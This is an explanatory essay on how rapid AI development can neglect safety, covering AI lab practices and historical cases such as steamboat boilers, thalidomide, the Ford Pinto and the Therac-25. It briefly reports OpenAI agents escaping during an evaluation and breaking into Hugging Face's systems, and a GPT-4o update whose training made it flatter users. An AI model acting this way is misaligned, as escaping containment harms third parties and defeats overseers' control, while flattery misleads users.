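# Neglect of safety and ethics in rapid AI development, and the unintended harm it risks

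## What neglecting safety means

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry say that companies racing to build and release AI systems pay too little attention to safety and ethics, and that the systems harm people as a result, even though neither the companies nor the users intend it. Others dispute this, mostly because harm alone does not prove neglect. Accidents can happen even at careful firms, and may not happen for years at careless ones.

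In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The groups allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems and keep racing anyway, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports, and no court has ruled on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that he believes companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers the essay.

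A rise in AI incidents does not by itself show that companies are neglecting safety. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which documented 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. But use was growing quickly too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, puts the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. More use brings more incidents even if no system gets worse. The definition of an incident drawn up by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also doesn't require fault, so a count based on it could include companies that did nothing wrong. As quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the definition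 covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants, up from 20 in the original. Participants gave a medical decision higher marks for quality when it ended well than other participants gave the same decision when it ended badly. People looking back at an AI accident can make the same mistake, so a charge of neglect needs evidence from before the harm, such as a memo, a test result or a warning.

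### Neglect, error, accepted risk and misuse

Safety research studies how a system can cause harm and how to prevent it. Safety practice applies existing knowledge through testing, monitoring, responding to incidents, and giving somebody the authority to stop. A firm can lack either one. Suppose a company's app tells parents how much medicine to give a child. The app treats every weight as kilograms, so a parent who types "40" for a child of 40 pounds gets a dose for a child more than twice as heavy. If the company doesn't know about the fault because nobody has studied how parents enter weights, it lacks safety research. If a tester finds the fault and tells her manager, but the company launches the app unchanged, it has the research but lacks safety practice.

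Neglect means leaving out an affordable safety measure against a hazard that was known or easy to discover. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers use "hazard" for a condition of a system that can lead to a loss, whether or not the loss has happened. The dosing app is hazardous from its first day on sale, and the company may be neglectful long before any child falls ill.

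A firm that looked properly for hazards and still missed one has made an honest error. People disagree about how common such errors are. Kroll and colleagues write that in disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, people knew the hazards well beforehand and did not act on them, but also that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. Both statements can be true, and the second is a reason not to assume that every accident involved ignored warnings.

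Some risks are known and worth taking. Surgeons operate even though a few patients will die from surgery, and a company may release a chatbot that sometimes states falsehoods because its users gain more than they lose. But a patient consents to her own surgery, while a company that accepts a risk to strangers has usually not asked them. Bengio and colleagues add that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and habits. This makes it easy to say later that a risk was accepted when nobody had weighed it.

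Deliberate misuse is different again. Unintended harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user aimed at, which excludes the fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, draws a similar line: an accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design, and abuse is a separate matter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a finer division:

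- misuse, where the user instructs the system to cause harm
- misalignment, where the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it
- structural risks, where harm comes from the dealings of many people, organisations or systems and no single one is at fault

Misalignment and mistakes both cause harm that nobody intended. Harm from structural risks is harder to attribute to neglect, because by definition a change in one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented it. A developer can also neglect its defences against misuse, but then the person who misuses the system shares the blame.

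### The four questions

Four questions separate neglect from these other cases:

1. Was the hazard known or knowable?
2. Was a remedy affordable?
3. Why was it not used?
4. Would it have prevented the harm?

Suppose a child has fallen ill after taking the dose the app recommended. The correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram. The child weighs 40 pounds, about 18 kilograms, and should have had roughly 270 milligrams, but the app recommended 600. Though investigators find no memo about the fault, they learn that the test plan once included a day of sample questions from parents, and that a manager cut that day of testing to launch before a competitor.

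The hazard was knowable, since a single day of testing would probably have exposed it. The remedy was one more box on the screen, asking for pounds or kilograms. That was clearly affordable by the Hand formula in American negligence law, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. The manager dropped the test because of production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, rivals or budgets to treat safety work as delay. The app's log shows that the parent typed "40" with no unit, so the extra box would very likely have prevented the overdose. The case therefore counts as neglect that caused harm.

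Small changes to the facts would alter the verdict. If the parent had typed the weight of the wrong child, the box would have made no difference, so the company would still have been neglectful, but its neglect would not have caused this illness. If the fault had appeared only on one rare model of phone that no sensible test would have included, the company would have made an honest error.

People disagree most about AI companies over why a firm left out a remedy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the organisations building AI drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organisational life. This includes the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The argument is mostly about motive, and a company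 that omits a cheap measure against a known hazard has neglected safety even if everyone there meant well. But the argument does change the cure, because replacing one manager will not help if the organisation would push the next one the same way. The paper also claims that a company can complete every safety process on its list and still end in catastrophe. If so, a finished checklist is weak evidence of care, and an investigator has to ask whether anything on it could have caught the hazard.

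### Why a firm may spend too little

Economists call a cost that a business imposes on outsiders an externality. A factory that pollutes a river does not pay for the dead fish, so it spends less on filters than it would if it owned the fishery. An AI company can underspend on safety for the same reason. If a safety test costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million in expected harm, it is worth doing. But if the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, it would be spending $1 million to save itself $500,000.

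Let *c* be the cost of a safety measure, *H* the expected harm it prevents, and *s* the share of that harm the firm would bear. A firm that considers only its profits buys the measure when *c* < *sH*, but society gains from it whenever *c* < *H*. The firm will therefore not buy a measure that costs between *sH* and *H*, even though society would gain from it.

AI lowers *s* in several ways. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Delay matters because the managers who saved money on safety may have left before the harm appears. Harms are hard to trace because one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third deploys the product and a fourth party uses it. Evidence is often missing too. Ezell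 and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack records of what an AI system did and the reasoning text it produced along the way. Without these records, a victim may never learn whose decision caused the injury.

An organisation can neglect safety even when its staff care about strangers. Engineers still need a budget and time in the schedule for safety work, and Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations often see risk assessment as something that adds cost and delays projects. Even employees' fear for their own lives is only a partial safeguard. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, remarks that developers keep the profits while society carries the harms. Employees of AI developers are exposed to those harms too, but one lab's caution does little to protect its staff from the recklessness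 of its rivals.

Safety research is expensive at the start, and once a lab publishes a discovery, its competitors can use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, the same problem that leads governments to fund basic science. This inference is based on how research markets usually behave, not on a measurement of the shortfall.

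Competition does not always worsen the neglect of safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider may spend too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates further down the chain. These results come from a game-theoretic model, not observations of real firms, but they suggest that the companies training language models are more likely to underspend on safety than the firms building products on them.

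Safety work often delays those companies. In his essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend). He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How a lab makes a model, and where safety work can drop out

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. This work has several overlapping stages, and a lab can skimp on safety at each of them.

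To build a model, a lab first gathers huge amounts of text, images and other material, mostly from the internet, then cleans and filters it. Filtering can keep dangerous information, such as information about biological threats, out of a model, but it takes work, and outsiders seldom learn how thoroughly a lab did it.

The next stage is pre-training. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. A typical task is to predict the next word of a text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly, repeating this across billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour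 by hand, engineers cannot read through it for faults as they might check a blueprint.

The lab then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The scores may come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as testing whether code runs. This is risky because the score captures only part of what the developers want. Users often approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can produce flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, and the company later wrote that the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial. The case shows how hard it can be to judge whether a failure was knowable in advance. Researchers had described the general tendency by 2023, but Ezell and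 colleagues stress that the cause of this failure was not obvious even to OpenAI. A lab can neglect safety at this stage by cutting back on checks of what behaviour its rewards encourage.

Before releasing a model, a lab runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Some are fixed sets of questions. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Shortening these evaluations is an obvious way to save time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes competitors who respond to a rival's breakthrough by releasing quickly and cutting short their planned evaluations. This is a general account of incentives, so showing that a particular lab cut its evaluations short requires evidence from that lab.

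Thorough evaluation can still miss things. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored almost the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Testing can also cause harm if the lab does not contain it properly. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line, escaped during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

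Evaluation results are supposed to feed into a safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Most frameworks consist of conditional promises, such as adding security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required a halt to further development at its highest level of danger until safeguards met a set standard. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. How well they work is uncertain, because few outsiders have checked compliance and the frameworks, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. The same company usually writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed, so it can neglect safety by weakening a threshold as well as by skipping a test.

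A lab makes more choices when it releases a model. It can open the model to a small group first or to everybody at once. It can keep the model on its own computers, where it can still withdraw or repair it, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that record the strength of its connections), which it cannot then recall. The lab also adds filters and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that accompanies each conversation. Changes to these need their own tests. In May 2025, after somebody altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, the chatbot brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

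After an AI system is released, someone has to monitor it, investigate complaints and fix problems. This work is easy to underfund because the product is already earning money and few people outside the company can see whether the work is being done. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that independent researchers studying deployed systems have to rely on incomplete incident databases, old or heavily aggregated chat records and public testing, while the companies hold the detailed usage data.

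## Steam boilers, thalidomide and the Ford Pinto, 1816–1978

Outsiders had trouble getting safety data from companies long before AI. In 1830 the US Treasury sent two investigators to find out why steamboats kept exploding. The boats' owners and officers refused to help, saying the explosions were none of the government's business, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

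### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, when the *Washington*'s boiler sprayed the crew with scalding water near Marietta, Ohio. Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the explosions that followed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that a steamboat captain counted 2,563 deaths from roughly 1818 to 1848, while a modern researcher counted 2,221.

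A steamboat boiler on the western rivers was an iron cylinder of water, with pipes called flues carrying hot gas from the furnace through it. The water had to cover the flues, because bare iron overheated and weakened. Bernhardt puts the usual depth of water above them at one inch. The engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so when a boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped while the fire kept boiling the water away. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi give this as the reason most explosions happened at or near docks in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994).

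Engineers had noticed that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, but they disagreed about why. Some thought that hot iron split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others held that water touching red-hot iron flashed into steam faster than the boiler could withstand, which gave them a reason not to add water when the level was low. A few blamed electricity. Many rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, so a slow rise seemed safe.

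The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, had started its own inquiry in 1830 but could afford only questionnaires. The Treasury gave it about $1,500 for experiments, the first federal money for private research. One team built an iron boiler and a smaller glass one with brass ends, which let them watch the water inside. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. They also showed that water did not break down into explosive gas. In a quarry outside the city, they fed steam slowly into a test boiler until it burst, showing that pressure did not have to rise suddenly to be dangerous. A second team built a machine to measure how heat weakened iron and copper.

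The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, and other estimates are higher. The law that followed was weak. It required inspectors to examine a boat "when called upon for that purpose", but set no criteria for passing it. Inspectors lived on the $5 that owners paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. In most inspections they only looked at the boiler, which could not reveal weak iron.

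The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court. Few victims sued, however, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Owners therefore expected to bear almost none of the harm.

The Institute's findings barely reached people working on the rivers either. Its report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long extracts from it, and the government printed 10,000 copies. For more than a decade, then, the country had safety research that it wasn't putting into practice.

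The U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law in August 1852. Inspectors had to fill each passenger boat's boilers with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A weak boiler would fail this test without killing anybody, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. The standard limit for a new boiler 42 inches across was 110 pounds per square inch. Owners had to provide a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, and inspectors could lock one safety valve to keep it out of the crew's control. Inspectors also licensed engineers, and the government paid for the inspections.

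Deaths from explosions on the western rivers then fell from about 1,190 in 1845–52 to about 580 in 1853–60, based on the tables that Langlois and colleagues compiled. Travel grew by roughly 70 percent between the two periods, so deaths per mile travelled fell by roughly 70 percent.

The 1852 Act was not the only reason explosions fell. Explosions per million miles of travel had already dropped by more than 90 percent between 1825 and 1851, as boilermakers and crews learned from experience. Langlois and colleagues projected that earlier trend forward and found that explosions after 1852 ran at a little over a third of the projected rate. They detected no effect from the 1838 law. When they repeated the analysis as if the stronger law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant drop, which supports the Act as a cause. But their estimate is rough, because they had only eight years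 of data from after the Act, and a pump that could feed a boiler at the dock had come into wide use just before it.

Steamboat owners knew of the hazard from 1816 onwards and could have reduced it without a correct theory of why boilers exploded. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended that boilers have a second, locked safety valve and undergo a pressure test like the one used on gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the panel, and federal law adopted both measures only 35 years later. According to Bernhardt, safety devices cost from tens of dollars to $150 or more. That was a real expense for owners who were short of cash, but a small one compared with the passengers' lives at risk.

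A steamboat engineer might disable a safety valve to win a race, but he might also do it because a boat that lost power in a swift current could hit the rocks and drown everyone aboard. Bernhardt found that even after 1852, inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170 pounds of steam pressure. An owner who never had his boiler tested is a clearer case of neglect than an engineer who ran one hard to escape a rapid, because only the engineer was trading one risk against another.

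Settlers in the West badly needed steamboats, which was a good reason to run them but not to leave their boilers untested. In the boats' defence, Langlois and colleagues calculate that explosions killed travellers at a rate of the same order as cars killed people for most of the twentieth century, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

### Thalidomide and the cost of delay

The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. The firm advertised it as exceptionally safe, largely because rodents survived enormous doses. Pregnant women took it for sleeplessness and nausea, although the firm had not tested it on pregnant animals.

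By 1960 doctors were reporting nerve damage in adults who had taken thalidomide for months. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, that he suspected the drug caused severe malformations in newborns, especially missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it from the German market later that month, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. Estimates of affected births worldwide usually start at 10,000, including around 5,000 in West Germany. Many of the children died soon after birth.

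The usual count for the United States is 17, in a country with more than three times West Germany's population. The difference was largely due to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The law then let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey judged Merrell's evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly while the company pressed her to approve the drug. After reading a letter about nerve damage in a British medical journal, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Some American women were still exposed, either through samples that Merrell had distributed through more than a thousand doctors as a supposed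 trial or because they had obtained the drug abroad.

It is hard to say whether Grünenthal could have known about the birth defects before it sold thalidomide. The law did not require tests in pregnancy, but some other drug companies were already running them on animals, so such a test was feasible. However, testing only pregnant rats could have missed the danger, because thalidomide generally does not cause the typical limb defects in rats, though it does in some breeds of rabbit.

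The nerve damage makes a stronger case. Grünenthal had reports of it well before it withdrew the drug, and could have stopped selling a sedative that had substitutes. But sales were growing fast, which gave the company a strong commercial reason to play the reports down. Stopping in 1960 would have prevented most of the birth defects, even though nobody yet knew about them. Kelsey did not foresee them either. She kept the drug off the American market because the company applying to sell it had to show that it was safe and hadn't done so. Such a rule can protect people from hazards no one has thought of.

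Congress responded in October 1962 with a stricter drug law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on this law in 1973. Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, and blamed the law for the whole shortfall. He also looked for a compensating gain, such as a smaller share of useless drugs among the new ones, and found little. He put the net loss to patients as equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

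His critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easy discoveries, and that it had also fallen in countries with looser laws. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If British firms faced the same scientific difficulties and lighter regulation, American regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar, which is a large effect but well short of the whole decline.

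FDA officials argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on old ones. If so, a count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost. The benefit of preventing a rare disaster is also hard to see in eight years of ordinary sales figures.

Delay can also kill. The death of a person who needed a good drug that arrived three years late matters as much as a death caused by a bad drug, but her family will probably never know what might have saved her. Supporters of deploying self-driving cars early make the same argument. Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but a regulator who treated every application as if it were thalidomide would do a great deal of harm.

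### The Ford Pinto and the Hand formula

The Hand formula, which the dosing-app example used, grew out of a lawsuit over a barge. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking, because the man who should have been aboard had left it unattended in a busy harbour. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. A precaution is owed when

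*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a $100 lock would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500 and the owner should buy the lock.

Ford's engineers made a calculation of this kind in 1973, and it became the most notorious memo in the history of the car industry. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the figures. Ford estimated the benefits of changing vehicles so that they would leak less fuel, and so catch fire less often, after a crash:

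| Harm prevented | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All harm** | | | **$49.5 million** |

The change would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million. That cost, *B*, was nearly three times the expected loss, *P* × *L*, so on these figures the formula did not require the change.

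The answer depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Subtracting the value of the injuries and burned vehicles from the cost leaves $124 million, or about $690,000 for each of the 180 deaths. By this calculation, the change was worth making only if a life was valued above that amount. If the value of an injury rises in proportion to the value of a life, the threshold falls to about $566,000. Ford took its figure of $200,000 a life from a 1972 federal estimate that drew heavily on lost earnings. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, which is far above the threshold even after adjusting for inflation.

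The number of deaths matters less. HSRI, a highway safety institute at the University of Michigan, estimated that the amended federal fuel-system standard would prevent 180 to 260 deaths a year once every vehicle complied. That estimate covers the whole standard, so it is not a direct check on Ford's figure. But even with 260 deaths in Ford's calculation, the benefits come to only about $66 million.

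Ford wrote the memo for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as part of its objection to a proposed rule. The memo concerned American cars in general, not just the Pinto, according to Overlawyered's summary of the law professor Gary Schwartz's findings. It counted the cost of deaths to society rather than what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits, and the regulator itself used values for human life. Schwartz's 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, showed that many people are wrong to believe the memo records a decision to let Pinto drivers burn because paying their families was cheaper than fixing the car.

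The table in Mother Jones supports Schwartz. Its heading refers to a rollover test, in which a tester turns a crashed car over to see how much fuel leaks, but the complaint about the Pinto was that its tank ruptured when another car hit it from behind. The table also covers 12.5 million vehicles, which was roughly a year's sales for the whole industry.

The memo therefore cannot explain why Ford designed the Pinto as it did, and the case against the company has to rest on other evidence. Ford wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. Critics said that it had rushed the design and that its own tests of prototypes had exposed the weakness at the rear, as Epstein, a law professor, recounted in 1980. Richard Grimshaw was badly burned in 1972, when another car, travelling at 28 miles per hour, struck the Pinto he was riding in. A California jury awarded him $125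 million in punitive damages because it believed Ford had sold the car knowing such injuries were inevitable, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a different crash.

According to evidence in the Grimshaw case, a stronger rear structure and related changes would have cost $15.30 a car. Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars in 1978, so the changes would have cost about $23 million for all of them. By then the regulator had counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end crashes. That comes to about $850,000 per death, ignoring injuries and assuming the changes would have prevented every death. The changes fail Hand's test at the value of life that regulators used in 1973, but pass easily at today's value. Leaving the cars unchanged would also have led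 to more deaths in later years, which strengthens the case for the changes.

Ford knew of the hazard and a remedy was cheap, which both point towards neglect, and the weight and price targets suggest a motive. The least certain part of the case is how many lives the remedy would have saved. Evaluations of the federal standard that Ford had opposed did not settle this. The regulator first estimated that the standard led to 400 fewer deaths a year, at a cost of $8.50 a car. It later found fewer fires in passenger-car crashes but no effect on deaths, and warned that crash records could not separate people killed by fire from those killed by the impact.

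## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1982–1993

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Its worst faults were in its software, where ordinary testing was unlikely to expose them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not find out much about how the manufacturer managed its software, so they explain what went wrong more fully than why.

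### The beam and the turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had the Therac-25 on the market by late 1982, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For shallow tumours, it used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made the dose even but absorbed most of the radiation. X-ray treatment therefore needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment.

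The equipment sat on a rotating turntable with three positions. One put the spreading magnets in the beam's path, and another put the target and flattener there. The third held a mirror that let the operator line up the patient by shining ordinary light along the same path while the beam was off. The beam's strength had to match the turntable's position. If the machine fired at X-ray strength without the target and flattener in place, the patient received the raw beam.

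Engineers knew of this hazard, and such machines traditionally had interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the right parts are in place. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. The Therac-20 was based on an older machine that could work without a computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left many of these checks to software.

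Much of this software was old. One programmer developed it over several years, starting from code for the Therac-6, a simpler X-ray machine, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. The Therac-20's good record over years of hospital use depended on both its software and its interlocks, and nobody knew how much of it was due to the interlocks. The record therefore didn't show that the reused code was safer than new code.

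### A safety estimate without data

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty parts or random electrical disturbances. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, without justifying either number.

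Such small numbers effectively remove a cause from the analysis. When either of two rare faults could lead to an accident, the combined probability is roughly the sum of the two. If a switch has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, adding 10<sup>-11</sup> for the computer raises the total by only a thousandth of one percent, so anyone reading the result would work on the switch rather than the computer.

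AECL could not have had the data to support these figures. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By a standard statistical rule, *n* hours without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would therefore rule out only rates above about one failure every 900 hours. If AECL meant 10<sup>-11</sup> as an hourly rate, confirming it would take about 34 million years of use without a failure.

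After the accidents, AECL commissioned a new analysis that did count software errors. It gave every kind of software error the same rate, 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

### The first three overdoses

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having electron treatment after surgery for breast cancer when she felt intense heat. She told the technician, "You burned me," and he replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads over the whole body kills half the people exposed. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. Still asked AECL whether the machine could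 deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers called back three days later to say it could not. The woman sued in November, but AECL still did not investigate.

On 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", and it stopped again. She made five attempts in all. Retrying was normal practice because the machine malfunctioned so often. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator said her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. The Hamilton patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

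AECL suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet AECL told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to shut a treatment down fully, so that the operator could not press "P" to continue. AECL instead cut the number of times the operator could do so from five to three.

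In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the burns and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out a malfunction partly because of the promised 100,000-fold improvement. The patient survived with scarring and a minor disability.

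### The quick edit

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up to correct the letter, then started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting off the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

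AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One said an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff also told him they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and another patient cried out. He died on 1 May. This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the steps with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually got Malfunction 54 to appear and discovered that it depended on how fast she edited. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer told Hager that he could not reproduce the malfunction. The engineer succeeded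 only after Hager told him to type faster.

The fault was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the order in which processes running at the same time happen to finish. The Therac-25's program ran several tasks that shared information. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence from AECL's own description:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen, which the program treated as the end of data entry.
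2. One task set the beam for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that bend it, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
4. The first task should have checked for changes throughout the eight seconds. A programming mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays, so it missed the correction.
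5. A second task, which controlled the turntable, picked up the correction and moved the electron equipment into place.
6. No part of the program checked whether the beam and the turntable matched. The screen displayed "beam ready", and the operator fired a beam set for X-rays with no target or flattener in its way.

A slower typist would have finished the edit after the magnets were set, and the program would have detected the change. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so the company made entry faster by letting them copy values with the return key.

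The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

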